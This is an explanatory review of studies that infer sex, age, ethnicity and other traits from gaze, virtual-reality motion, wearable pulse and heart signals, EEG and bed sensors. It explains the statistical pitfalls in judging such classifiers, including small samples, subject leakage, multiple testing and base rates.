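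The problem is clearest in small samples. Haria and colleagues repeated their experiment with 45 people and five runs to compare their method with an earlier study of 45 adults. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 77.5%, depending on the features and algorithm. Each run tested only nine people, so one more correct answer raised its score by 11 points. Haria and colleagues present the 77.5% as an improvement of 7.5 points on the earlier study, but their own result with 370 people suggests that most of the improvement was luck. By the simple formula above, the earlier study's 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

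Varoquaux also found that small brain-imaging studies tend to report higher accuracy than large ones. He suggests that chance produces both high and low scores in small studies, and that the high ones are more likely to be published. The pattern is less clear in research on gender and gaze, where the highest score, nearly 80%, came from one of the larger studies, with 405 people.

### Worked case: 100 recordings from each player

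Nair and colleagues recruited their Beat Saber players in April 2023 through the social media accounts of BeatLeader, a website where players compete for high scores and upload recordings of their games. Their survey had about 50 questions and drew 1,006 responses. They divided each of the 50 traits they wanted to infer into two classes.

They scored the models first on each recording separately, then on one guess per player, made by averaging the model's outputs over all 100 of that player's recordings.

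| Trait | Recordings right | Players right | Players tested | p for players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the controller | 85.9% | 91.7% | 60 | below 0.001 |
| Height | 76.5% | 86.7% | 60 | below 0.001 |
| Age | 64.9% | 78.3% | 60 | below 0.001 |
| Ethnicity | 59.7% | 70.0% | 60 | below 0.001 |
| Income | 55.0% | 68.8% | 80 | below 0.001 |
| Sex | 56.5% | 63.0% | 100 | 0.006 |
| COVID-19 in the past year | 54.4% | 55.0% | 100 | 0.136 |

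The model's high scores for body measurements would be lower on a full group of players. For traits measured on a scale, the researchers usually left out people in the middle, and telling tall people from short ones is easier than classifying everybody. For height, they used 191 players, although 838 people had given theirs.

The model identified players' sex correctly in 56.5% of 10,000 recordings. That would be 13 standard errors above chance, too far to be explained by luck, if the recordings were independent, but they came from at most 100 players, with 100 recordings each. If the model mistakes a woman for a man in one game because of her height or the way she swings her arms, it will probably do so in her other games too, so her hundredth recording adds very little new evidence about women in general.

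Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an approximate formula for how many independent cases such data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recordings, $m$ is the number per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same person. If $\rho$ is 0, each recording counts as an independent case, and if it is 1, only the number of people matters. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, the 10,000 recordings are equivalent to about 330 independent cases, and 56.5% is 2.3 standard errors above chance. With a $\rho$ of 1, it is 1.3 standard errors above, which is not significant.

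The last row of the table shows how misleading it can be to count recordings instead of players. A model that guessed whether players had recently had COVID-19 was right for 54.4% of recordings, with a $p$ below 0.001. It was right for 55 of 100 players, and guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

The two scores for sex also show how persistent the errors were. If a model is right 56.5% of the time and its errors in different recordings are unrelated, a majority vote over 100 recordings will be right for about 90% of people. Nair and colleagues got 63%, so the model evidently kept misclassifying the same players. A majority vote over each child's 13 windows is therefore less likely to raise the virtual-classroom score from 70.8% to close to 95%.

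Counting players is much better than counting recordings, but the 100 players are not quite 100 independent cases. The researchers drew a new test group of 20 players for each of several random splits and added up the results, so the same player could be counted more than once. This must have happened for reaction time, where they list 140 test players but had only 98 available. For sex, they had 763 players available, but women were a small minority, so some women were probably counted twice.

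The number of splits also varied from three to seven, and the paper doesn't explain how it was chosen. The traits with the highest scores mostly had three splits, and those with lower scores had more. If the researchers added splits when a result was not yet significant, the $p$-values are too low, because each added split was another opportunity to reach significance by chance.

### Testing 50 traits at once

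At the 0.05 threshold, two or three of 50 useless models would pass the test on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 92%.

The 41 traits above chance are far more than luck would explain. Nair and colleagues also ran their trained models on random inputs and found that the 50 real scores were clearly higher as a group. Recordings of the game therefore reveal a good deal about players. But these results concern the traits as a group, so they don't show which of the weaker individual results are real.

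One of the 41 looks like an error. The model guessed political orientation correctly for 58 of 100 players, and the paper gives a $p$ of 0.044. That is the probability of getting 59 or more right by chance. The probability of getting 58 or more right is 0.067, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 traits, the threshold becomes 0.001, and a model tested on 100 players must get at least 66 right. The result for sex, with 63 right and a $p$ of 0.006, misses that threshold. It passes the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted results. The milder procedure seems more reasonable here because so many of the other traits were clearly predictable.

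Sex had another advantage over most traits. The researchers adjusted the model's settings, such as its size and learning rate, to make the results for sex and controller grip as significant as possible, then used these settings for all 50 traits. The paper does not say whether the players used for this tuning were also in the test groups. If they were, the score for sex is somewhat too high.

With 100 players, the margin of error around 63% accuracy is at least 9 points in each direction. The model probably picked up something related to sex, but the study is too small to distinguish a weak signal (54% accuracy) from a moderate one (72%).

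### Choosing the best result

Researchers usually try several algorithms, sets of features and ways of cutting up the recordings, then report the best model. If they use the test scores to choose it, the chosen model is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score will be too high.

Varoquaux demonstrated this with brain scans of one person looking at faces and places. He reversed the labels in every other scanning session, so no model should have done better than chance. Then he ran nearly 50 standard versions of the analysis. With data from all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With four sessions, the best version scored 71%, so a researcher who reported only that version would have appeared to find an effect where there was none.

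Baygin and colleagues calculate how much picking the best of 50 models inflates accuracy when every model is right 86% of the time. If the models' scores on 200 test cases are independent, the highest score will average 91.2%. On new test cases, the model with that score would average 86%.

Choosing features can inflate accuracy even more when there are many to choose from. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, 60 people each have a random label and 10,000 random features. Choosing the features that best match all 60 labels before splitting the people into training and test sets gives 93.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% when the features are chosen using only the training set.

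Datta and Miranda Soberanis found the same effect in real data, using blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without it. They chose 50 out of 22,277 measurements of gene activity. The AUC was 0.998 when they used everyone's diagnoses to choose, and 0.711 when they used only the training group's. Choosing the measurements that varied most, without looking at the diagnoses, did not inflate the score.

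The inflation is usually smaller with fewer features and more cases. Roth found that choosing features on all the data raised AUC by 0.018 on average in datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, and hardly at all in others. Choosing the best model by its test score raised AUC more, by about 0.04. For a model with an AUC near 0.78, that increase corresponds to about three percentage points of accuracy.

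The virtual-classroom study had only 43 features, so a jump like the one in the blood data is implausible. The researchers also chose the models' settings without using data from the test pupils.

The paper is less clear about which data the researchers used for the other choices. It describes the whole procedure as nested cross-validation, in which every choice is made within the training data, and says that this included the window length. But the researchers chose 60 seconds by comparing the five models' performance at ten lengths, and the paper does not say whether these scores came from validation or test pupils. It also does not say whose data determined the order in which they removed features, or whose scores led them to keep 24. It does say that they calculated the Shapley values for the final ranking on test data.

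If the researchers chose the 24 features by their test scores, part of the rise from 65.5% to 70.8% came from luck. An effect as large as the one Roth found would account for more than half of that rise. His datasets mostly had unrelated rows, though, and the 43 feature sets here overlapped so much that their scores probably rose and fell together, which would reduce the effect of luck. The 65.5% figure is safer because it involved no feature selection, although the choice of window length may have raised it slightly.

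The same doubt applies to Haria and colleagues' 65.2%. They tried two, four, six and eight features and kept two because these gave the highest accuracy. An optimisation program then adjusted how much weight to give fixations and saccades, which raised the score from 63.7% to 65.2%. The paper doesn't describe using a separate group of people to make these choices. For both studies, around 64% or 65% seems easier to defend than the best score.

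### The same person in training and test sets

Leakage occurs when a model's training uses information that would not be available in real use. One form is choosing features using the test data. Another is using the same person's recordings in both training and testing, which a person-disjoint split prevents. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) calls this second form subject leakage. According to *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), it can make a model's errors look much rarer than they are.

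Baygin and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented dataset of 30 people and 20 recordings each. Accuracy is 97% when the recordings are divided at random between the training and test sets, and 71% when all of a person's recordings are kept in the same set. The 97% is a fair estimate of how well the model would label new recordings from the same 30 people, but not from anyone else.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured the effect on real voice recordings from 24 people with Parkinson's disease and eight without it, with six or seven recordings per person. Splitting the recordings at random gave an AUC of 0.892, while splitting them by person gave 0.693. They kept the model and the number of test groups the same, so the difference came from the split. In a second dataset, with about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, a model seemed to predict symptom severity slightly, but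 once they split the data by person, it did no better than predicting the average severity for everyone.

If the same people appear in both the training and test data, repeating the split many times doesn't help, because the model can recognise them every time and the scores will agree closely. Shuffling the gender labels can expose the problem, but only if all of a person's recordings receive the same new label. A model that still beats chance must then be recognising individuals, since the shuffled labels are unrelated to gender.

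Such errors are common. Roth cites a survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that had found leakage in 648 papers across 30 fields by mid-2024. Haria and colleagues, Nair and colleagues and the virtual-classroom researchers all kept each person on one side of the split, so leakage does not explain their results. But a study that reports 90% or more from a few dozen people, without saying how it divided them, may well have measured how recognisable those people are.

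### Worked case: 20 women and 80 men

Researchers usually test their models on equal numbers of women and men, but many real groups are not evenly split. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time for each sex might be applied to a university course with 20 women and 80 men.

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Men | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

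The model labels 38 people "woman", and only 14 of them are women, a precision of 37%. Its error rate is no higher than before, but there are four times as many men as women, so the men it mislabels outnumber the women it labels correctly.

Always answering "man" would be right for 80 of the 100 students, while the model is right for 70. But the model's balanced accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% for always answering "man". Studies of groups of unequal size should therefore report balanced accuracy.

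If $\pi$ is the share of women, and the model is right with probability $a$ for each sex, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + (1-a)(1-\pi)}$$

If a model is right 70% of the time for each sex, its precision (the share of its "woman" labels that are correct) is 70% when half the group are women, 37% when a fifth are and 11% when one in 20 are. For 90% of the "woman" labels to be correct in this course, where a fifth are women, the model would have to be right about 97% of the time for each sex.

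AUC does not show how much less reliable a classifier's positive labels become when positive cases are rare. Baygin and colleagues give an example of a classifier that finds 68% of the positive cases and correctly rejects 96% of the negative ones. In a group where half of the cases are positive, 94% of the classifier's positive labels are right. In a group where one in 20 is positive, only 47% are right, although the AUC is 0.934 in both groups.

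The model also labels 38% of the students as women, nearly twice the true share. Someone who knew that it was right 70% of the time for each sex could recover the true share, since (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20, but still wouldn't know which students were women.

The model's labels still give some information about individual students. Before the model is used, each student has a 20% chance of being a woman. The chance rises to 37% for a student labelled "woman" and falls to about 10% for one labelled "man". However, 37% is too low to justify treating a student as a woman because of the label.

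### What a study should report

Baygin and colleagues point out that it is not enough for a paper to say that it used "10-fold cross-validation", since this leaves out what the researchers divided and when they made their choices. A reader needs to know:

- how many people of each class took part, and how many recordings each of them contributed;
- whether any person appeared in both the training and the test data;
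- the full table of hits and errors, next to the score for always guessing the larger class;
- the share of people classified correctly, as well as the share of recordings;
- how many features, window lengths, models and traits the researchers tried, and whose data they used to choose among them;
- a margin of error based on the number of people;
- the precision to expect in the group where somebody would use the model.

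## Which other signals reveal sex, age or ethnicity?

Pulse recordings from a smartwatch reveal the wearer's sex much more reliably than gaze does. The best models are right about 97% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% in most studies of eye movements. Models that use brain waves reach about 90%. Scores for body motion in virtual reality range from 65% to 94%, depending on the game, but they come from only 20 people. Models can also estimate a person's age from the pulse to within about three years on average. There is much less evidence on ethnicity.

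### Pulse and heart recordings from watches

*Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023) used data from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, whose volunteers are adults in the United States with an Apple Watch. The watch automatically records the pulse by PPG for 60 seconds several times a day. To record an ECG, the wearer has to hold a finger of the other hand against the watch for 30 seconds. The researchers, who work at Apple, had about 20 million pulse recordings from 141,207 people and 3.7 million ECGs from 106,643 people.

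They trained a foundation model for each signal without using anyone's sex or age. A foundation model learns from a large amount of mostly unlabelled data, and researchers can then adapt it to many tasks.

### How a model can encode sex without labels

The model is a neural network that turns each recording into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding. The researchers took two recordings of the same person from different times and distorted them slightly, for example by adding noise. They then trained the network to give these two recordings similar embeddings and to give different people's recordings dissimilar ones. The main part of the quantity that training minimises is

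$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_j')/\tau)}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the embeddings of person $i$'s two recordings, $N$ is the number of people in the batch (usually 256), and sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. $L$ falls when the embeddings of a person's two recordings become more alike or when those of different people become less alike. The constant $\tau$ was 0.04, so even a 0.1 increase in similarity makes the exponential about 12 times larger.

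A network can only do well at this task by picking up stable differences between people. Identifying one person among 256 takes eight yes-or-no answers, and sex can supply up to one of them. If women's and men's pulses differ in shape, encoding that difference helps the network rule out many of the other 255 people. The difference is then encoded somewhere in the 256 numbers, although nobody has labelled it.

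Reading it out takes only a simple classifier. The researchers averaged each person's embeddings and computed a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{256}h_{256}$$

They chose the weights using one group of people, whose sex they knew, so that the score was close to 1 for one sex and 0 for the other. Then they tested the weights on different people. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, $w_0$ is 0.5, and the other weights are 2 and −1. Someone with the embedding (0.2, −0.1) scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, and someone with (−0.2, 0.1) scores 0. A weighted sum cannot capture complicated patterns, so if it predicts sex well in the test, the embeddings already separated women from men.

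| What the researchers predicted | From PPG | From ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, from all of a person's recordings | AUC 0.993 | AUC 0.951 |
| Sex, from a single recording | AUC 0.961 | AUC 0.904 |
| Over 50 or not, from all recordings | AUC 0.976 | AUC 0.916 |
| Age, from all recordings | average error 3.19 years | average error 6.33 years |

Abbaspourazad and colleagues do not state how many people they tested the sex classifier on. For most questions about health conditions, they tested more than 16,000 people, and a similar number here would make the margin of error well under one percentage point. They also report a type of F1 score that equals accuracy when each person gets exactly one label. By that measure, the classifier correctly identified the sex of 97.3% of people from PPG and 89.2% from ECG.

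Training a network to recognise people across different days also made their sex much easier to infer from its embeddings. When the researchers instead paired two distorted copies of the same recording, the AUC for sex fell from 0.993 to 0.870 for PPG and from 0.951 to 0.854 for ECG. A company could train such a network only to tell users apart, or to detect illness, and still end up with embeddings that reveal sex.

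However, signals that identify people more reliably don't always reveal more about their sex and age. The network was better at matching ECGs to people than at matching pulse recordings (PPG), but PPG revealed more about sex and age.

The comparison between PPG and ECG is not entirely fair. There were five times as many PPG recordings, and they covered about 93 days per person on average, against 23 for ECG. A PPG model trained on a similar number of recordings to the ECG model still reached an AUC of 0.989 for sex. PPG also did better when each guess used a single recording, although a PPG recording lasts twice as long as an ECG and contains four optical channels instead of one electrical channel.

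Heart rate alone seems to reveal much less than the full pulse wave. Abbaspourazad and colleagues cite an earlier study that predicted sex from heart rate over time and scored 0.703 on the same F1 measure, compared with 0.973 in their own study. Another study combined heart rate with wrist movement and reached an AUC of 0.934. The datasets differ, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

### Newer models from 2025 and 2026

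*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same Apple study but replaced the raw signals with 27 measurements that a watch and phone calculate, such as step count, walking speed, step length, resting heart rate and body mass. Each input to the model was a week of hourly values. The paper used data from 161,855 people and kept a fifth of them, up to about 32,000, for testing.

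| Input | Sex (AUC) | Age (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Average and variation of the 27 measurements | 0.931 | 7.89 years |
| New model of the 27 measurements | 0.999 | 3.67 years |
| Earlier PPG model | 0.997 | 2.89 years |
| Both models together | 0.999 | 2.46 years |

The near-perfect AUC of 0.999 is probably inflated. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 27 measurements come from formulas that already use the wearer's age and sex. Estimates of calories burned are probably among them. The new model may therefore be partly recovering what people entered when they set up their watch. The PPG model avoids this problem by using the raw signal, so its AUC of 0.997 is better evidence of what the body itself reveals.

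The same models can detect pregnancy, a protected characteristic. Combined, they distinguished weeks when a woman was pregnant from weeks when she wasn't with an AUC of 0.921. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a balanced cut-off would correctly classify about 84% of the weeks in each class. If one week in 100 came from a pregnant wearer, only about 5% of the "pregnant" labels would be correct. That would make the label useless for most medical purposes, but an advertiser might still find it useful.

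Results from hospital data are lower. In *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3.4 million pairs of ten-second ECG and PPG recordings. It predicted gender with an AUC of 0.900 and an accuracy of 81.3% on about 51,400 recordings from a critical-care database. They don't give the number of people tested. Five alternatives, most of them existing foundation models, scored between 0.656 and 0.880 on the same task.

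One of these was Chronos, a general-purpose model for forecasting time series. Its embeddings gave an AUC of 0.770, about the same as the virtual-classroom model would have under the bell-curve assumptions. So even a model not designed for heart signals can produce embeddings that contain some information about gender.

It is hard to say why the hospital scores are so much lower than Apple's. The patients were ill, each guess used ten seconds of data instead of weeks or months, and the training sets came from different devices. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

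### Brain waves

*Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* (van Putten, Olbrich and Arns, 2018) showed that a neural network can tell a person's sex from an EEG fairly well, which neurologists can't do by eye. The researchers used recordings from six laboratories of 1,308 healthy adults sitting with their eyes closed. They trained the network on 1,000 people and tested it on the other 308. For each person, they averaged 40 of the network's guesses, each based on two seconds of data.

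The network was right for 81% of the 308 people. The best of 100,000 simulated sets of random guesses scored 63%. A much simpler model, based on the strength of the beta waves (fairly fast rhythms, here 12 to 25 cycles per second), reached 70%. Electrodes on one side of the head were enough to reach 75% or 76% accuracy.

The 81% may be slightly too high. The researchers reported the best of several network designs (the others scored between 61% and 74%) and don't describe using a separate group of people to choose it. But later studies have found even higher accuracy, so the basic result seems solid.

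*Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* (Tveter, Tveitstøl and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest accuracy. The researchers used recordings of 1,780 people aged 5 to 21, with equal numbers of each sex, and divided the people into five groups of 356. Each group served once as the test set, while the researchers trained on three of the others and used the fourth to decide when to stop training. Their best single network predicted sex correctly for 90.7% of people. By the simple formula from the previous section, the margin of error is a little over one percentage point, compared with about four for the 2018 study.

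| EEG study | People tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| van Putten and colleagues (2018) | 308 adults | 81% |
| Bučková and colleagues | 144 adults with depression | 83% |
| Truong and colleagues | 197 young people | 87% |
| Tveter and colleagues (2024) | 1,780 people aged 5 to 21 | 90.7% |

The figures for Bučková and Truong come from the comparison by Tveter and colleagues. Truong's team used an overlapping set of young people, so the rise from 87% to 90.7% probably reflects differences in methods or amount of training data. The rise from 81% could also reflect age.

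The network classified 88.0% of two-second pieces correctly. A majority vote over 40 pieces raised this only to 90.7%, so most of the errors persisted, as they did with headset recordings.

These recordings are also far better than those from consumer devices. Tveter and colleagues used 129 channels and van Putten and colleagues used 24, while an EEG headband has only a handful of electrodes, so its accuracy could be much lower.

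### Body, hand and face motion in virtual reality

A single study allows a direct comparison between gaze and other signals from the same people. *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) used a headset to record the body motion, hand joints, facial expressions and gaze of 20 people, who each spent five or six minutes in each of ten popular virtual-reality apps. The researchers cut the recordings into one-second chunks and summarised each chunk with simple statistics. They put all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set, so each test set contained about four people.

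| Signal (20 people, scored per one-second chunk) | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| Body motion | 65–94% |
| Hand joints | 73–87% |
| Facial expressions | 68–78% |
| Gaze | 49–60% across the attributes tested |

The ranges arise because the researchers scored different kinds of app separately. For body motion, height seems to explain most of the variation. The headset's highest position while the wearer was standing was among the most important features for predicting gender, and the apps that revealed height best also revealed gender best.

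| Kind of app | Gender score | Height score |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | 65% | 44% |
| Interactive navigation | 75% | 52% |
| Moving on the knuckles like a gorilla | 78% | 69% |
| Social | 85% | 80% |
| Shooting | 90% | 90% |
| Archery | 92% | 90% |
| Rhythm games | 94% | 100% |

For the height score, a guess within five centimetres counts as right. The two columns have a correlation of 0.98. When people sit down to fly a simulated plane, which hides their height, the gender score drops to 65%.

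Twenty people are too few for these scores to be reliable, however many one-second chunks they supply. If the model gets one person wrong throughout, the score falls by about five points. The model must get at least 15 of the 20 people right for a result to be statistically significant, so neither the 65% for flight simulation nor any of the gaze scores is clearly better than guessing. Nair and colleagues got only 63% for sex from 100 players of a rhythm game, compared with 94% here.

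A further problem is that F1 depends on how many people are in each class. Jarin and colleagues report scores of 70% to 95% for inferring whether someone is organised from their body motion, but only 63% to 70% for age. It would be surprising if the way people move revealed how organised they are better than it revealed their age. One possible explanation is that most participants gave the same answer. If 17 of the 20 had called themselves organised, a program that always answered "organised" would have an F1 of 92% for that class.

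The study's design also puts gaze at somewhat of a disadvantage. One second of gaze contains only a few fixations, and the features, unlike those in the virtual classroom, did not record what people were looking at. Short chunks limit body motion much less, because height barely changes from one second to the next.

### How the signals compare

| Signal | Study | People tested | Data behind each guess | Result for sex or gender |
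|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse (PPG) | Abbaspourazad and colleagues | not given | all of a person's recordings | 97% accuracy |
| Heart (ECG) | Abbaspourazad and colleagues | not given | all of a person's recordings | 89% accuracy |
| Pulse and heart in hospital | Liu and colleagues | not given | 10 seconds | 81% accuracy |
| Brain waves | Tveter and colleagues | 1,780 | 80 seconds | 91% accuracy |
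| Brain waves | van Putten and colleagues | 308 | 80 seconds | 81% accuracy |
| Body motion | Jarin and colleagues | 20 | 1 second | F1 of 65–94% |
| Gaze in a lesson | Virtual-classroom study | 280 | 1 minute | 71% accuracy |

From these numbers, physiology and body size appear to reveal more about sex than attention does. Voice, which changes physically at puberty, fits the same pattern. But the real gap is smaller than the table shows, because the heart and pulse studies had several advantages over the gaze studies.

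One advantage is the amount of data per person. Averaging recordings from many days removes much of the variation between them, and no gaze study has had months of data on each person. A fairer comparison uses a single pulse recording, which lasts a minute, like the windows in the virtual classroom. To convert the AUC of 0.961 for one recording into accuracy, the bell-curve assumptions give

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

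where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$. The result is about 89%. (The formula seems to work reasonably well here: for the hospital model's AUC of 0.900 it gives 82%, and the actual accuracy was 81.3%.) So one minute of pulse is right about 89% of the time and one minute of gaze about 71%.

The pulse model also had the advantage of training on more people. Apple's researchers had more than 100,000, while the virtual-classroom researchers had 280. Nobody has published a gaze model trained on that scale, and one might do better than 70%. The brain-wave and gaze studies are closer in size. The 2018 EEG study had 1,308 people and reached 81%, while the student project at the NEMO museum had 1,242 and reached 70% with gaze. That gap is smaller than the one between gaze and pulse.

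Comparing the virtual-classroom pupils' gaze with adults' pulses also puts gaze at a disadvantage, because the pupils were 11 or 12 and many bodily differences between the sexes develop later. But youth alone doesn't prevent high accuracy, since the children and young people in the 2024 EEG study were classified correctly about nine times in ten.

Attention also depends on the situation. A person looks at different things in a lesson, a museum and a film, while their height and arteries stay much the same. This may be why the accuracy of gaze models has stayed around 65% to 70% even as samples have grown, though researchers may also not have found the right features yet.

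### Age and ethnicity

Models can estimate age from signals that a person makes no effort to provide. In *BCG-FM*, Kjaer, Han and colleagues (2026) used a sensor strip in a bed to record the body's tiny movements with each heartbeat and breath. They work for Eight Sleep, which makes the bed. They trained a model on unlabelled recordings from 136,575 people, then used it to estimate the ages of about 4,700 healthy users, with an average error of 3.26 years for those between 18 and 70.

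They needed few labels. A simple weighted sum had an average error of 4.38 years when trained on the known ages of 500 people, and 5.45 years when trained on 50. A network trained from scratch on 3,372 people did no better than the weighted sum trained on 500, with an error of 4.41 years. A company with a foundation model can add a new attribute by asking a small number of users about it.

Whether an error in years is large depends on how much the ages vary. The bed model accounts for about 78% of the variation in age ($R^2$ = 0.78). If the errors and ages follow bell curves, always guessing the average age would have been off by about seven years, so the model roughly halved the error.

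Kjaer and colleagues compare their result with those of other models and warn that the errors are not directly comparable.

| Signal | People in the study | Average error in age | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse from a watch, healthy people | 6,700 | 2.43 years | 0.88 |
| Bed sensor, healthy people | 4,600 | 3.26 years | 0.78 |
| Brain waves during sleep, clinical patients | 13,000 | 5.80 years | 0.70 |
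| Full sleep-laboratory recording, clinical patients | 65,000 | 7.33 years | 0.77 |
| Hospital ECG, clinical patients | 1.55 million | 8.38 years | 0.71 |

The sleep-laboratory model's error is more than twice the bed model's, but both explain almost the same share of the variation in age. The laboratory's patients probably had a much wider range of ages, which allows larger errors. The watch's pulse model has the lowest error and explains the most variation, though it was tested only on people who described themselves as healthy.

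No study of ethnicity is on a similar scale. The Apple researchers report results for sex, age and body mass but not for ethnicity. Jarin and colleagues report F1 scores of 51% to 73% from body motion and 78% to 86% from facial expressions, again from 20 people and one-second chunks. Nair and colleagues' model correctly inferred the ethnicity of 70% of 60 players. When 20 people are split by ethnicity, some groups may contain only three or four, and a model tested on so few can score well because of traits those individuals happen to share.

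## What is the model responding to, and does it work on other people?

A model that labels recordings correctly must have found some pattern that differs between women and men, but its accuracy doesn't show where the pattern comes from. There are four main possibilities:

- Bodily difference. Men are taller on average, which raises the headset, and differences in the heart and skull affect electrical recordings.
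- Learned or social behaviour. People may look, sit or gesture in ways they have picked up from those around them.
- Recording artefacts. An artefact is a part of a recording that does not come from what the researcher meant to measure, such as a heartbeat in a recording of the brain.
- Correlated traits. The model may detect something else, such as age, that tends to go with the label.

What causes the pattern affects whether the model will work in other settings. A person's height stays the same from one game to the next, but an artefact may disappear when the equipment changes.

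### Heartbeats in recordings of the brain

Electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity from the heart, eyes and muscles as well as the brain. In *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers* (2023), Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues tried to find out which of these signals a neural network uses to detect sex. They trained the network on hospital EEGs from 1,140 adults and tested it on 142 others. The sex labels came from hospital records, which presumably matched the patients' legal documents. They kept the network small, with 6,400 parameters compared with 9 million in van Putten and colleagues' 2018 EEG study, so that they could trace which moments of a recording influenced each guess.

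The network's balanced accuracy was 78%, but the moments that most influenced its predictions coincided with the main spike of the heartbeat. The researchers then used independent component analysis, which separates the mixed electrode signals into likely sources, to remove the components that matched heartbeats and eye movements. After they retrained the network on the cleaned data, its balanced accuracy was 74%, and the influence was spread evenly over time.

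A four-point drop is only about six of the 142 test patients, so its exact size is uncertain. The change in timing is better evidence that the network had been using the heart.

Yet when the researchers trained a similar network on the heart signal alone, it was right only 58% of the time, no better than chance. They suggest that the difference between the sexes may arise as the signal travels from the heart to the scalp. In that case the artefact carries information about anatomy, and two of the four routes overlap. The network may also have been too small, since Apple's researchers reached 89% from a single ECG channel with far more data.

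Jochmann and colleagues also damaged the cleaned recordings on purpose and retrained the network each time.

| Change to the cleaned recordings | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Keeping only one frequency band | 70–74%, depending on the band |
| Shuffling the time points, which destroys the shape of the waves | 68% |
| Shifting each electrode's signal in time, which destroys the pattern across the scalp | 61%, not significantly above chance |

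The network could detect sex from an EEG without the shape of the waves, but not without the pattern across the scalp. Jochmann and colleagues take this as a sign that anatomy is one cause, because the brain's size and mix of tissues affect how signals reach the electrodes. They would have expected some frequency bands to work much better than others if the brain activity itself differed. They stress that detecting sex from an EEG is not evidence that female and male brains function differently.

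Artefacts could matter in the virtual classroom too. The researchers excluded 31% of the boys and 22% of the girls for unfinished lessons or poor eye-tracking signal. If the remaining boys' recordings also had more gaps than the girls', a model could partly be responding to the gaps. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by counting the gaps in each group's recordings.

### Behaviour that people may have learned

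Clear examples of learned behaviour are harder to find. In the data that Haria and colleagues used, women looked at the left eye of the faces about a third more than men did, and men looked at the right eye nearly 50% more than women did. No obvious physical difference explains this, but the data don't show that people learned it either.

*Gender expression and gender identity in virtual reality* provides more direct evidence of cultural influence. It draws on observations of and interviews with users of VRChat, a platform where people meet as avatars and some wear full-body trackers. It concludes that cultural background plays a significant role in how users express and perceive gender, and that users can defy traditional norms. The study did not test a classifier, but a model trained on movement on such a platform could partly be learning a local convention, which people elsewhere may not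 share and which anyone can drop.

### Marital status from a sabre game

Nair and colleagues provide the clearest example of a correlated trait. Their model correctly guessed the marital status of 73.3% of 60 Beat Saber players. Marriage presumably doesn't change how people move in the game. The researchers think the model was probably detecting age, since older players are more likely to be married, but they didn't test this and say they cannot easily determine the causes of their results.

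A rough calculation shows what the age explanation requires. The same team's age model was right for 78.3% of players. Suppose a program used that model and answered "married" for everyone it placed in the older group. If a share $x$ of players have the marital status that their age group suggests, and the errors about age are unrelated to marriage, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.783x + 0.217(1-x)$$

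To reach 73.3% accuracy, $x$ would have to be 91%, which seems high. But with only 60 players, the margin of error is about 11 points. If the true accuracy were 62%, an $x$ of 71% would be enough. So age may explain the whole result or only part of it. A direct test would be whether the model can distinguish married from single players of the same age.

The same problem can affect medical models. Depression and Alzheimer's disease are more common in women, and Parkinson's disease is more common in men. Jochmann and colleagues point out that a network trained to detect one of these diseases from an EEG might partly be detecting sex. They also checked for the reverse problem in their own data and found that diseases and medication differed too little between the sexes to explain their result.

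### Why importance scores do not reveal causes

A feature ranking, such as the SHAP ranking from the virtual classroom, describes how a model uses its inputs. It doesn't explain why girls and boys differ, and a feature can rank highly even when they don't differ on it.

Suppose a headset records its wearer's height but often gets the floor level wrong. It records a 165 cm woman as 177 cm, an error of +12 cm, and a 178 cm man as 173 cm, an error of −5 cm. From the recorded heights alone, the woman seems taller. If the model also receives the error, it can subtract it and recover the true heights. Removing the error from the model's inputs would make the model less accurate, so the error would rank as an important feature, although on average it is the same for women and men.

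Jochmann and colleagues similarly warn that part of a pattern their network has learned may be the same in both sexes and may only help the network find the right moment in a recording or rule out a wrong one.

Even when a feature differs between groups, several causes can produce the same ranking. In the virtual classroom, frequent head movement made the model more likely to predict "boy". Perhaps the boys were more restless, found the lesson less interesting or had used headsets more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare girls and boys with equal headset experience, for example, or change the lesson and see whether the difference remained.

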